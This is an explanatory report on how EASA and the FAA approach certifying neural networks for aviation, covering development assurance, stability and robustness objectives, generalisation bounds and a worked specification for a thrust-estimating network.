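# Formal robustness properties in aviation guidance for certifying machine learning

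## What must be shown before a neural network is approved for aviation use?

Before aviation authorities approve an aircraft, onboard equipment or a system for managing air traffic, they ask the organisation seeking approval (the applicant) for evidence that it is safe enough for its job. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by training on examples. Companies want to use neural networks for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as spotting other aircraft in a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are working with industry to decide what evidence applicants should provide for a neural network. Part of that evidence concerns robustness, which is roughly whether the network still behaves acceptably when its input is noisy, unusual or designed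 to cause errors. A formal robustness property states part of this requirement mathematically, so that engineers can try to prove that the network meets it.

EASA's concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), outlines what the applicant is expected to show. The learned function should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, cope with unseen data, and be robust in all foreseeable conditions. How to show this is less settled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of US research that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

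### How aviation assures ordinary software

Before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a safety assessment to determine what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the consequences determines the assurance level, which is how rigorous authorities require development to be. The levels for airborne systems are A, where a failure could be catastrophic, B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor).

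Developers then normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent text as ED-12C. The FAA accepts the standard as one means of compliance, but not the only one, in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An applicant who chooses it must achieve and document every required result, called an objective, for the assigned level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA circular as far as practicable.

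A cabin-pressure monitor might be required to warn the crew when cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet. Developers refine this into a more detailed requirement to compare the filtered sensor value with 10,000 and set a warning flag if it is greater, and then into a line or two of code. They record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any line to the requirement that justifies it.

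Testers also work from the requirements, and Chen explains in an account of the standard that each requirement needs both normal tests and robustness tests. A normal test of the monitor would feed in 10,500 feet and check for the warning. A robustness test would feed in minus 90,000 feet, which no working sensor could report, or no value at all. Robustness in this older sense means sensible behaviour on invalid inputs and in abnormal conditions.

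Another check, structural coverage analysis, evaluates the tests themselves. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how engineers record which parts of the code ran during the requirements-based tests. If a branch never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level C, every statement must run. At level B, every decision must also produce each possible outcome, and at level A, testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can independently change its outcome. Level D requires no structural coverage and only tests of the high-level requirements, as EUROCAE confirmed in a clarification of the standard.

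### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and repeats this layer by layer. A reviewer could trace every line of it to a requirement and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves, because that depends on the weights. There may be millions of them, and no requirement explains why one is 0.31 and not 0.29. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also identifies a problem with the high-level requirements. The intended behaviour emerges from training examples instead of conventional "shall" statements, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make an aircraft.

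Structural coverage works even less well for neural networks. Ordinary code branches, so a test of the pressure monitor at 5,000 feet does not run the warning code, and coverage analysis reveals the gap. A network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. For example, an aircraft detector could reach full coverage by processing one photograph of empty sky.

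Conventional tests do not resolve two further difficulties. First, unintended behaviour is hard to detect in rare conditions or on data unlike the training data. Second, developers train a network on powerful computers with one set of tools, then run it on a constrained avionics computer with another, which can introduce small discrepancies.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021; SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), better known as the Statement of Concerns, describes the gap between existing standards and the needs of machine learning (ML). It reviews the software, hardware and system standards, assesses whether each is compatible with a typical ML development, and outlines what a new standard would have to provide. The committees that produced it are now writing a standard for ML.

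SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that August, restates the finding. Conventional approval assumes that engineers design from knowledge, that people can read and audit the design, and that source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, data drive the design, people cannot directly understand the resulting model, and its low-level design does not trace directly to functional requirements.

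This conclusion comes from comparing documents with a development method, not from an experiment, and it applies to only part of the existing process. The committees leave the standards for whole systems in place. EASA also keeps the requirements-based approach at system level and finds the problem in the design layers that rely on learning. The safety assessment still applies, as does a requirement such as "report traffic within a stated distance", but applicants lack an accepted way to connect that requirement to the network's weights.

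### Who issues what

EASA prepares European aviation safety rules and issues acceptable means of compliance and guidance, including the concept papers. The FAA issues US rules and advisory circulars, and for novel technology it also records project-specific agreements in issue papers. G-34, the artificial intelligence committee of the engineering standards organisation SAE International, issues reports and recommended practices on machine learning in aviation. WG-114, a EUROCAE working group, issues the same work under EUROCAE numbers, including the draft joint standard ARP6983 / ED-324. ISO/IEC SC 42, the joint artificial intelligence subcommittee of two international standards organisations, issues standards for every industry, including the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

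A committee's standard carries regulatory weight once an authority accepts it, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C. Until that happens for machine learning, applicants negotiate how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace negotiated with the FAA over a function that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, in which a compact neural network replaced a more computationally demanding calculation. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two agreed on a method of compliance in an approved issue paper.

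The case shows that an authority will accept evidence for a network under existing rules. However, it is an undemanding case because the function only advises, the pilot remains involved, and the assurance level is D, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA addresses the gap with what it calls learning assurance. The older term, development assurance, covers the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA's definition of learning assurance in Issue 02 keeps most of that wording but refers instead to errors in "a data-driven learning process". It also requires the result to generalise, meaning perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, and to be sufficiently robust.

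Engineers assure a neural network as part of an ML constituent, a single unit made up of one or more machine-learning models and the data processing they need. For an aircraft detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales each camera image before it reaches the network, and perhaps the code that converts the network's raw output into a position on a display.

Each constituent has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating parameters, with their ranges and distributions, within which engineers designed it to work. The detector's ODD might cover distance to the other aircraft, daylight, image contrast and camera blur from vibration. Ranges can depend on one another, so a designer might accept heavy haze at one kilometre but not at five. EASA also allows the ODD to be narrower than the surrounding system's operating conditions, so the aircraft may fly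 in weather that its detector cannot handle, provided the system accounts for this.

Aviation development is usually drawn as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In a joint project that ended in March 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision software for aircraft, turned the V into a W. The W has a second dip because developers in effect build the network twice, first by training it and again by converting it for the aircraft's computer. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports the follow-up project of 2020–2021, which worked through the remaining steps with a visual traffic detector as the example.

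1. Engineers write the requirements for the ML constituent, define its ODD and state what the data must contain.
2. They collect images, label the aircraft in them and divide the images into separate training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate network designs and the computers and software for training.
4. They train the candidates. The training set adjusts the weights, and the validation set helps to settle choices such as the number of layers. The model as it stands at the end is the trained model.
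5. They evaluate the trained model on the test set and pass what they learn about its failures to the safety assessment. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the trained model to run on the target computer, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. The result is the inference model.
7. They verify the inference model. Execution time and memory matter as for any software, and engineers must also find out whether the conversion cost any accuracy.
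8. In an independent check, they confirm that the data met the requirements and that developers used them correctly throughout.
9. They test the completed system against its own requirements, as in conventional development.

In practice, developers repeat parts of this loop many times, which creates a risk at step 5. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on the test set must control this carefully, or they may invalidate the guarantees about new data. If a team keeps whichever model scores best, the test images have influenced the design, and the winning score will tend to overstate the model's performance on new data.

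Cima and colleagues also report that other aviation projects have tried the W-shaped process successfully. Seven of the report's thirteen authors worked for Daedalean, which develops such systems commercially, and the report includes a disclaimer that it is not binding advice. The report is better evidence that the process is workable than that a network developed through it is safe.

### What a proof adds to a passed test

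Steps 5 and 7 lean heavily on tests, and tests sample. A small calculation shows what they can miss. Take a toy network with one input x, say a scaled airspeed reading, and the output

f(x) = 3·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

Let the ODD run from x = 0 to x = 5. A perturbation is a bounded change to an input, such as sensor noise. Here the noise shifts x by at most 0.1, and the applicant wants this to change the output by no more than 0.2.

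A tester tries x = 2, 3 and 4, adding 0.1 to each. The output changes by 0.1 each time, so all three tests pass. But the requirement does not hold below x = 1, where the second term is zero and the output rises three times as fast as the input. For example, raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output from 1.5 to 1.8.

The slope of f is exactly 1 for every reading between 1.9 and 2.1, so the output stays within 0.1 of f(2). This proof covers infinitely many readings, including all those that no one tested. It establishes a local property, which is a property that concerns only the inputs near one given input. For a camera-based detector, a local property might be that changing pixels by up to two grey levels each never makes the detector miss the airliner in one particular photograph.

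A global property applies to every input in a defined domain. The applicant's requirement is global, and it fails on the range from 0 to 5. It holds on the range from 1 to 5, where the slope is 1 throughout. It would hold on the whole ODD if the applicant relaxed the output limit from 0.2 to 0.3. For the cruise-altitude function, a global property might be that the network never recommends a level above the aircraft's ceiling for any permitted weight and temperature.

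A formal method is a mathematical technique for checking such a statement. It proves the statement, finds a counterexample (here, 0.5 and 0.6), or gives no answer, perhaps because the calculation ran out of time. The toy network has only three straight pieces, which can be checked by hand, but real networks can have vastly more, so engineers use software to check them. Testing every possible input is impractical. If each pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image may rise one level, fall one level or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 4,700 digits.

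A proof covers only the property it states and the model it analyses. A detector that always reports "no traffic" satisfies every limit on how much its output may change, because its output never changes. Engineers therefore still need labelled images to test whether a detector detects aircraft. A proof about the trained model also does not automatically hold for the inference model, whose rounded weights define a slightly different function. Cima and colleagues treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees be preserved when the trained model is converted to the inference model.

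Aviation guidance already allows for formal proof in software. The FAA's 2017 circular on DO-178C recognises a formal methods supplement, DO-333 / ED-216, which applicants may use only together with the main standard. In *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the FAA notes that formal methods may help to detect runtime errors, including arithmetic overflow and division by zero. It still recommends that developers of level A and B software consider protections that act while the program runs, because analysing the code without executing it may not be adequate on its own.

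## What do EASA's concept papers mean by stability and robustness?

Engineers need an exact definition of robustness before they can prove that a network is robust. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02) uses the term broadly. Formulas can express some of the requirements it covers, but others are described through examples such as fog and snow.

The definitions are in an annex, and the matching objectives are in the section on learning assurance. Objectives numbered LM concern training and the trained model, and those numbered IMP concern the conversion of that model into an inference model. EASA accompanies most objectives with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence it expects to accept. EASA cautions that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

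### The two parts of robustness

EASA defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. For an ML constituent, it divides the robustness objectives into two groups, generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions cover five kinds of harder input:

- A singular point is a point where a mathematical function is undefined or stops being well behaved, for instance because its slope jumps.
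- An edge case has a rare value of one ODD parameter, such as unusually thick haze.
- A corner case has rare values of at least two parameters at once, such as thick haze and a very low sun.
- An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, perhaps because a new camera recorded it.
- An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause an error.

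These definitions leave applicants to decide what counts as "rare", which depends on the distribution they write into the ODD and has no numerical threshold. Applicants must also decide which singular points to check, because EASA does not explain this. The toy network in the previous section has only two, where its straight pieces meet, but a large network can have a vast number.

Stability has its own entries in the annex and does not fit neatly into either group. A little camera noise in an ordinary image is not an adverse condition, and generalisation concerns average performance rather than the effect of a slight change to one image.

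### Stability of the model and of the learning algorithm

For a model f, EASA describes stability as keeping the relation between inputs and outputs under small perturbations, and gives a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, δ and ε are positive numbers, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. If two inputs differ by less than δ, their outputs must differ by less than ε. For a network that estimates the distance to a runway, δ might represent the camera's normal noise and ε might be ten metres.

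The formula does not specify how to measure the difference between two images. Suppose one disturbance shifts every pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale image by two grey levels, and another shifts a single pixel by 200. The disturbances have sizes 2 and 200 if size is the largest change to any pixel, but both have size 200 if it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The choice of measure therefore determines whether faint noise across the whole image and a single bright speck count as equally large when compared with δ.

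The formula is also harder to apply to a detector that returns only 1 for "aircraft" and 0 for "no aircraft". If an aircraft fades into an empty sky over a series of images, in steps smaller than δ, the output has to switch from 1 to 0 at some step, and a change of 1 breaks the condition for any ε below 1. If the ODD contains all those images, only a detector that always gives the same answer satisfies the formula throughout. An applicant could instead apply the formula to the detector's numerical confidence score, or leave out a zone around the switching point.

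Learning-algorithm stability is a property of the training procedure. EASA describes it as ensuring that the resulting model does not change a lot when the training data change, but it gives no formula.

Neither algorithm stability nor model stability implies the other. A learning algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same steeply sloping function is perfectly stable, but the model it returns is not, because a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. If an algorithm instead returns a constant function equal to the first label in the training set, the model is perfectly stable, but the algorithm is unstable because correcting that one label changes the model's output for every input.

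### Generalisation bounds: LM-04 and LM-14

Under LM-04, the applicant provides quantifiable generalisation bounds. A bound limits the gap G between the model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. It usually takes the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where P is the probability over possible training sets. EASA uses the same letters as in the stability formula with different meanings: ε is now the tolerated gap, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

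As an example, EASA gives a bound that depends on the number of training examples n and on the VC dimension d. The VC dimension measures the complexity of a family of models, as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way:

G < √( (d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. For example, suppose d is one million, the team has ten million training images, and δ is 5%. With natural logarithms, the bound is about 0.55, so a detector that errs on 1% of its training images might err on 56% of images in operation. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the team would need about 124 billion images.

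The alternative is a testing-phase bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. For a fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true error rate exceeds the measured one. With about 15,000 independent test images, the excess is below one percentage point with 95% confidence. The images must represent operating conditions and not have been used to choose the model.

Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the anticipated bounds against the test set and records the evidence. Engineers can use the result as a safety margin on the model's measured performance. If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the learning process more tightly or changing the surrounding system.

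These bounds concern average error. A detector could stay well within its bound and still stop detecting a particular aircraft when the camera shakes, so the stability objectives address a separate risk.

### The learning algorithm: LM-11

For LM-11, the applicant provides an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithms. EASA lists replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors as possible disturbances of the training set. Instability can also come from random starting weights, the optimisation method, or the tuning of settings such as the learning rate. EASA anticipates evidence that the applicant has managed these effects, evidence that also helps to show that training is repeatable.

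A team might train its detector 20 times, each time with new starting weights and 1% of the images replaced, and compare the miss rates. Similar rates would be some evidence of stability, but two detectors that each miss 1% of aircraft may miss different ones. EASA does not specify whether to compare average scores or individual outputs.

A neighbouring objective, LM-08, partly overlaps with this one. It requires the applicant to show that variance, which EASA defines as error from sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training set, stays within a numerical limit set beforehand.

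### The trained model: LM-12, LM-13 and LM-16

Objective LM-12 is the closest to the δ–ε formula. Under it, the applicant verifies the trained model's stability over the whole ODD and documents the result. EASA anticipates evidence from verification cases for disturbances expected in operation, such as sensor noise. These cases should cover nominal inputs (ordinary inputs inside the ODD), singular points, edge cases and corner cases. Objective LM-02 separately requires the applicant to set stability metrics and acceptable levels before training.

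This evidence is weaker than the formula, which covers every possible change smaller than δ and not only the disturbances that engineers anticipated.

LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. EASA anticipates three sets of test cases as evidence. The first covers singular points and edge or corner cases within the ODD, such as snow and fog in computer vision. The second covers out-of-distribution inputs, and the third covers adversarial inputs, which testers devise rather than derive from the requirements. EASA also considers formal methods promising here, although current research limits them to local evaluations.

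The concept papers leave unclear what counts as passing an out-of-distribution test. Taken literally, the definition of robustness requires the detector to perform as well on a strange image as on an ordinary one. But under the definition of an ODD, the constituent operates nominally only inside that domain. Other objectives suggest a more modest aim, in which the applicant specifies how the constituent will detect out-of-distribution inputs and designs the system to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD. An applicant could therefore argue that the system passes if it flags the strange image and disregards the detector's output.

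Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. EASA expects the applicant to check that the test procedures and results are correct, that any discrepancies are justified, and that verification covers every requirement. The performance evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters, and the stability evidence should cover the whole ODD.

Covering pairs is far less work than covering every combination. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 1,125 pairs of ranges from different parameters, but nearly ten million combinations of all ten. Tests of every pair would include thick haze with a low sun, but might never combine both with heavy camera vibration. EASA does not offer the same option for stability. Whether anyone can cover a whole ODD is a separate, difficult question.

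### The inference model: IMP-09 and IMP-10

EASA also calls for both kinds of verification on the inference model. IMP-09 concerns stability, and the anticipated evidence is the same as for LM-12, including coverage throughout the ODD.

IMP-10 concerns adverse conditions. Its list of evidence includes edge or corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs but, unlike the list for LM-13, omits adversarial inputs and singular points. An applicant could therefore run adversarial tests only on the trained model, although an altered image that causes no error in that model might still cause one in the converted model on the aircraft. IMP-06 partly fills this gap by requiring the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the model properties identified beforehand. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as formal methods.

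The completeness checks differ in a similar way. IMP-12, the counterpart of LM-16 for the finished constituent, includes coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters but not the check that stability evidence covers the whole ODD.

The division between trained and inference models also determines what an applicant must repeat after a change. If an approved function moves to another airport, EASA considers that the stability and robustness objectives for both models apply again. If the same model moves to a different onboard computer, EASA expects no change to LM-11 through LM-14, but IMP-09 and IMP-10 apply. An applicant who buys a ready-trained model and converts it still has to satisfy LM-12 and LM-13, though the supplier's documentation may be enough for LM-04 and LM-11.

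### Which assurance levels the objectives apply to

EASA adjusts its objectives to the assurance level in a table that runs from AL 1 (strictest) to AL 5. Airborne levels A, B and C correspond to AL 1, 2 and 3, and level D corresponds to AL 5. The software levels for air traffic management, SWAL 1 to 4, correspond to AL 1, 3, 4 and 5. At each level, EASA either expects the applicant to satisfy an objective, expects this with independence (so that the developer is not the only one to judge the work), or leaves it to the applicant's discretion.

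LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09 and IMP-10 appear to apply at every level. LM-04, LM-11, LM-14 and LM-16 appear to apply at AL 1 to 3 and to be discretionary at AL 4 and 5. This pattern is consistent with a restriction on unsupervised learning, in which developers train a model without labels. A draft of Issue 02 covered only supervised learning. The final version allows unsupervised learning only at the lowest level, partly because LM-04 and LM-14 may be harder to satisfy without labels.

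EASA will not initially accept airborne items at levels A or B, or air traffic items at SWAL 1 or 2. Airborne level C remains open, although the table puts it in the same column as SWAL 2. On this reading, all eight objectives currently apply only to airborne level C. A level D applicant must verify stability over the whole ODD under LM-12 but may skip LM-16, which includes checking that the evidence covers the ODD.

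### Sorting five hard cases

Camera noise in flight falls under LM-12 for the trained model and IMP-09 for the inference model. The same noise in the training images falls under LM-11, because it could change the model that training produces. If a failing camera fills half the image with static, the change is no longer small, and the image falls under the out-of-distribution tests of LM-13.

Fog in a runway camera image is one of EASA's examples for LM-13. The fog is an edge case if it is rare within the ODD, and part of a corner case if it coincides with another rare condition. At an airport where fog is common, the applicant might define the ODD so that the same image is nominal. If the ODD excludes dense fog, EASA calls the image an outlier.

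LM-12 also applies to fog, because the model must be stable at edge cases too. The δ–ε formula then compares two similar foggy images rather than a clear image and a foggy one, which differ far too much for a small δ.

An aircraft type that is missing from the training set is harder to classify. A new airliner that resembles the existing ones may only be a matter of generalisation, which falls under LM-04 and LM-14. An unusual design, such as an airship, may be what EASA calls a novelty. It would be outside the ODD if the ODD had a parameter for aircraft shape, but its distance, lighting and contrast are all within the existing ranges, so checking those ranges would not reveal the problem. LM-13 is then the closest objective, and the engineers may also need to revise the ODD. LM-12 would not help, because a detector can miss the airship consistently, with or without noise.

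LM-13 covers crafted images as adversarial cases. EASA describes an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object there. This change is too large for the stability formula to apply. Other attacks alter pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. If such a change is smaller than δ and moves the output by ε or more, it is also a counterexample to model stability. Tests with random noise can easily miss it, because the attacker searches for the most damaging combination of pixel changes. A proof of the δ–ε formula would rule out every such attack within δ.

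Crafted images also fall under three information-security objectives, IS-01 to IS-03. These require the applicant to identify threats specific to machine learning, document a way to reduce them, and verify that the protection works. For the verification, EASA refers to the adversarial tests of LM-13.

Wrong labels in a training set fall under different objectives depending on their cause. If annotators mislabel some images by mistake, LM-11 and the data objectives on label accuracy apply. If an attacker changes the labels, EASA classifies this as poisoning and treats it mainly under the security objectives. LM-11 is a weak defence against poisoning, since an analysis of small random errors is little help in predicting the effect of labels chosen to have the greatest effect on the model.

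EASA mentions a technique called STRIP for checking a model for poisoning before it enters service. The tester blends an input with other images and watches the model's prediction. If the prediction hardly changes despite such heavy disturbance, the model may be responding to an attacker's hidden trigger.

### Where the terms came from and what changed after 2021

Some of this vocabulary comes from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), the 2020 report on EASA's first project with Daedalean. EASA adapted its definition of generalisation from that report. It also cites the report for the weakness of bounds on large models and for the disturbances listed under LM-11. The annex gives no source for the δ–ε formula. EASA cites the follow-up report, CoDANN II, for methods of explaining a network's output.

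The first version of the concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01, December 2021), separated the terms less clearly. It defined robustness as producing expected outputs while an input varies within a region, and did not define stability. It also quoted a two-part definition of robustness from a white paper by DEEL, a certification working group in Toulouse: performing the intended function on abnormal or unknown inputs, and responding equivalently to inputs near one another. These parts correspond roughly to LM-13 and LM-12, respectively, in Issue 02.

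The objectives changed number as well as content, so a reference to "LM-12" or "LM-13" is ambiguous without the issue.

| Subject | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and robustness metrics set before training | Not listed in LM-02 | LM-02 |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | LM-11, together with model stability | LM-11 |
| Sensor noise, trained model | LM-12, as robustness | LM-12, as stability |
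| Edge, out-of-distribution and adversarial cases, trained model | LM-12 | LM-13 |
| Check of generalisation bounds | LM-13 | LM-14 |
| Sensor noise, inference model | IMP-08, as robustness | IMP-09, as stability |
| Edge and out-of-distribution cases, inference model | IMP-08 | IMP-10 |
| Adversarial cases, inference model | IMP-08 | Not listed in IMP-10 |
| Final check of the data and the trained model | DM-11 | DM-08 and LM-16 |

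In the old LM-11, EASA asked for an analysis of the stability of both the algorithms and the trained model, but the anticipated evidence dealt only with fluctuations in the training data. The new version removes this mismatch. Sensor noise came under LM-12, where EASA modelled the first tests on the robustness tests of DO-178C. Issue 02 drops the comparison with DO-178C and gives stability its own objective, which requires coverage of the whole ODD.

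The final check also became more specific. In Issue 01, EASA asked for confirmation that the model had reached its expected guarantees on generalisation and robustness, and said it might request this only at higher levels of criticality. LM-16 lists the coverage that the applicant must confirm.

Most of these changes make the demands more precise or more extensive. Adversarial inputs are an exception. EASA anticipated adversarial tests for the inference model in Issue 01, but the corresponding objective in Issue 02 no longer mentions them.

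## Which properties must an applicant specify, and who sets the limits?

EASA expects applicants to set their own limits on a model's stability and robustness. Under objective LM-02 of Issue 02 (March 2024), the applicant records before training how it will measure both qualities and which levels it will accept. EASA says acceptable levels generally depend on the use case, and the size of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD. It does not prescribe a measure of distance between inputs, an input bound δ or an output bound ε.

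### Where the limits come from

Under DA-02, the applicant captures the requirements that the surrounding system places on the ML constituent. These include safety requirements, such as performance and reliability, as well as functional, operational, information-security and interface requirements. DA-02 does not list stability, but a required accuracy is the natural starting point for ε.

Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and, where applicable, traces them to the operating conditions of the wider system. EASA tells applicants to identify edge and corner cases at this stage to prepare for the work on stability. They should also define infeasible corner cases, which lie outside the intended function, such as an air temperature of 40 °C at 25,000 feet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes a tabular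 language for describing an ODD.

Under DA-04, which covers data quality, the applicant states the required accuracy and resolution of the data for each operating parameter. These requirements help in choosing δ.

Some limits chosen under LM-02 will not trace to any higher requirement. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant validates these "derived requirements" and passes them to the safety assessment. For example, if the training team decides to tolerate altitude errors of 50 feet, it should tell the safety engineers. The applicant also describes in its planning documents how it selected and validated the LM-02 requirements, so the authority can object early.

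EASA applies LM-12 but not LM-02 to ready-trained models that the applicant buys and converts. The applicant must therefore verify the model's stability, although no objective requires it to specify an acceptable level of stability. It would have to derive that level from the DA-02 requirements, which still apply.

Issue 02 includes worked examples, but one of the most detailed does not help an applicant set numerical limits. In it, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, trained a network to predict how fast aircraft climb and descend. EASA reports that the network's robustness "remains to be investigated", with tests planned on abnormal data such as an unknown airport. The older calculation takes over if the network proves fragile.

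### Why the numbers carry the content

The stability formula requires input changes below δ to keep output changes below ε. It is easy to satisfy if the applicant may pick any values for δ and ε. If a network is continuous (its output never jumps) and its domain is closed and bounded (for example, every input has a fixed minimum and maximum), then its output has a largest and a smallest value. The formula then holds for every δ if ε is greater than the difference between those two values.

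The toy network in the first section produces outputs from 0 to 7 on its ODD, so with ε = 8 it satisfies the formula whatever the noise. An applicant could prove this in one line, but the proof would not show whether the network can tolerate a noisy sensor.

A very small δ has a similar effect. The toy network's output never rises more than three times as fast as its input, so with ε = 0.2 the formula holds for δ = 0.06. But this result is no use to an applicant whose sensor can be off by up to 0.1.

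### When a network replaces a physical model

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slower, more detailed one. Airbus is interested in surrogates because the qualified models that engineers develop usually need a lot of memory and computing time (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*). An aircraft could carry a surrogate of a physics model that authorities have already validated.

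EASA applies all the usual learning-assurance objectives to surrogates and adds two. Under SU-01, the applicant captures the accuracy and fidelity of the reference model, the detailed model that the network imitates. The surrogate's accuracy should match the reference model's credibility, or the applicant should compensate for the shortfall. Under SU-02, the applicant identifies, documents and mitigates the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. EASA warns that strong discontinuities in the physics may make a surrogate hard to define properly.

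A reference model makes specification easier in one respect, because engineers can use it to calculate the expected output for any input. EASA even allows a test set drawn entirely from the reference model. But a machine learning model that agrees with the reference model may still differ from the aircraft, so the applicant needs to account for both the machine learning model's error relative to the reference model and the reference model's error relative to the aircraft.

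### A worked specification with three sensors

The figures in this example are illustrative. A network estimates the maximum thrust of an aircraft's engines from airspeed, altitude and outside air temperature, replacing a slow engine simulation. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, Cofer (2023) identifies networks like this, with a few sensor inputs of known range, as a sensible place to start. He suggests they could support functions up to level A, although EASA does not yet accept levels A or B.

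The aircraft weighs 200 kilonewtons (about 20 tonnes), and the system uses the thrust estimate to predict its climb gradient, the height it gains per unit of distance. The gradient is roughly thrust minus drag, divided by weight. Suppose the prediction must be within 0.8 percentage points of the true gradient, and engineers allot 0.5 points of this to thrust and the rest to drag and weight. The thrust estimate may then be wrong by up to 0.5% of 200 kilonewtons, or 1,000 newtons (N).

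Let x be the true conditions and x′ the sensor readings. Let f be the network, R the engine simulation and T the true thrust. The total error cannot exceed the sum of three smaller ones:

|f(x′) − T(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − R(x)| + |R(x) − T(x)|

The last term is the simulation's own error, which the applicant captures under SU-01. Suppose it is at most 300 N. The middle term is the network's error in copying the simulation, and the team allows 200 N for it. That leaves 500 N for the effect of sensor errors, so ε = 500 N.

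A different team might add the squares of the errors, as engineers often do for independent random errors. That would leave √(1,000² − 300² − 200²), or about 930 N, for ε, nearly double the other limit. LM-02 does not specify which method is right.

The team takes δ from the sensor specifications. A reading may differ from the true value by up to 3 knots for airspeed, 100 feet for altitude and 1 °C for temperature. If the requirement were instead that two airspeed sensors should lead to similar estimates, the team would need to allow a difference of 6 knots, because one sensor might read 3 knots high and the other 3 knots low.

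The ODD covers airspeeds from 150 to 300 knots, altitudes from 0 to 25,000 feet, and temperatures within 30 °C of the standard value for the altitude. The team can now write the property in full. For all conditions (v, h, t) and (v′, h′, t′) in the ODD:

|v′ − v| ≤ 3 knots, |h′ − h| ≤ 100 feet and |t′ − t| ≤ 1 °C ⇒ |f(v′, h′, t′) − f(v, h, t)| ≤ 500 N

The property does not cover a true airspeed of 299 knots that the sensor reports as 301, because the reading is outside the ODD. The input monitor that EASA expects under EXP-05 should catch that case.

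Before training, the team should check that the simulated physics meets the limit. Suppose that, in the simulation, an error of 3 knots changes thrust by at most 60 N, one of 100 feet by at most 90 N, and one of 1 °C by at most 210 N. Together they change it by at most 360 N, so a perfect copy of the simulation would meet the limit. If ε were 300 N, a perfect copy might fail, and the applicant would be favoring networks that respond too little to the weather.

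If each of the three sensors stays within its stated tolerance 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one sensor is outside its tolerance about 14% of the time. Covering 99.7% of each sensor's errors would reduce this to about 1%, but if the errors are normally distributed, it would also make every δ about 50% larger. If thrust changes in proportion, even a perfect copy of the simulation could then change by 540 N, which is more than ε allows. The team would have to fit better sensors, improve the simulation or ask the system designers for a larger budget. The phrase "representative of the ODD" does not specify what percentage of sensor errors to cover.

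### Choosing a measure of distance

The thrust property has three input bounds, in knots, feet and degrees, but EASA's formula has only one, δ. Because the units differ, the team could divide each error by its own tolerance and take the largest result, which lets the property fit the formula with δ = 1.

If the team instead squared the three scaled errors, added them and took the square root, the same bound of 1 would cover only 52% of the original region by volume. The other 48% consists of cases where two or three sensors have large errors at once. The sensor specifications permit these cases, so only the first measure matches the specifications.

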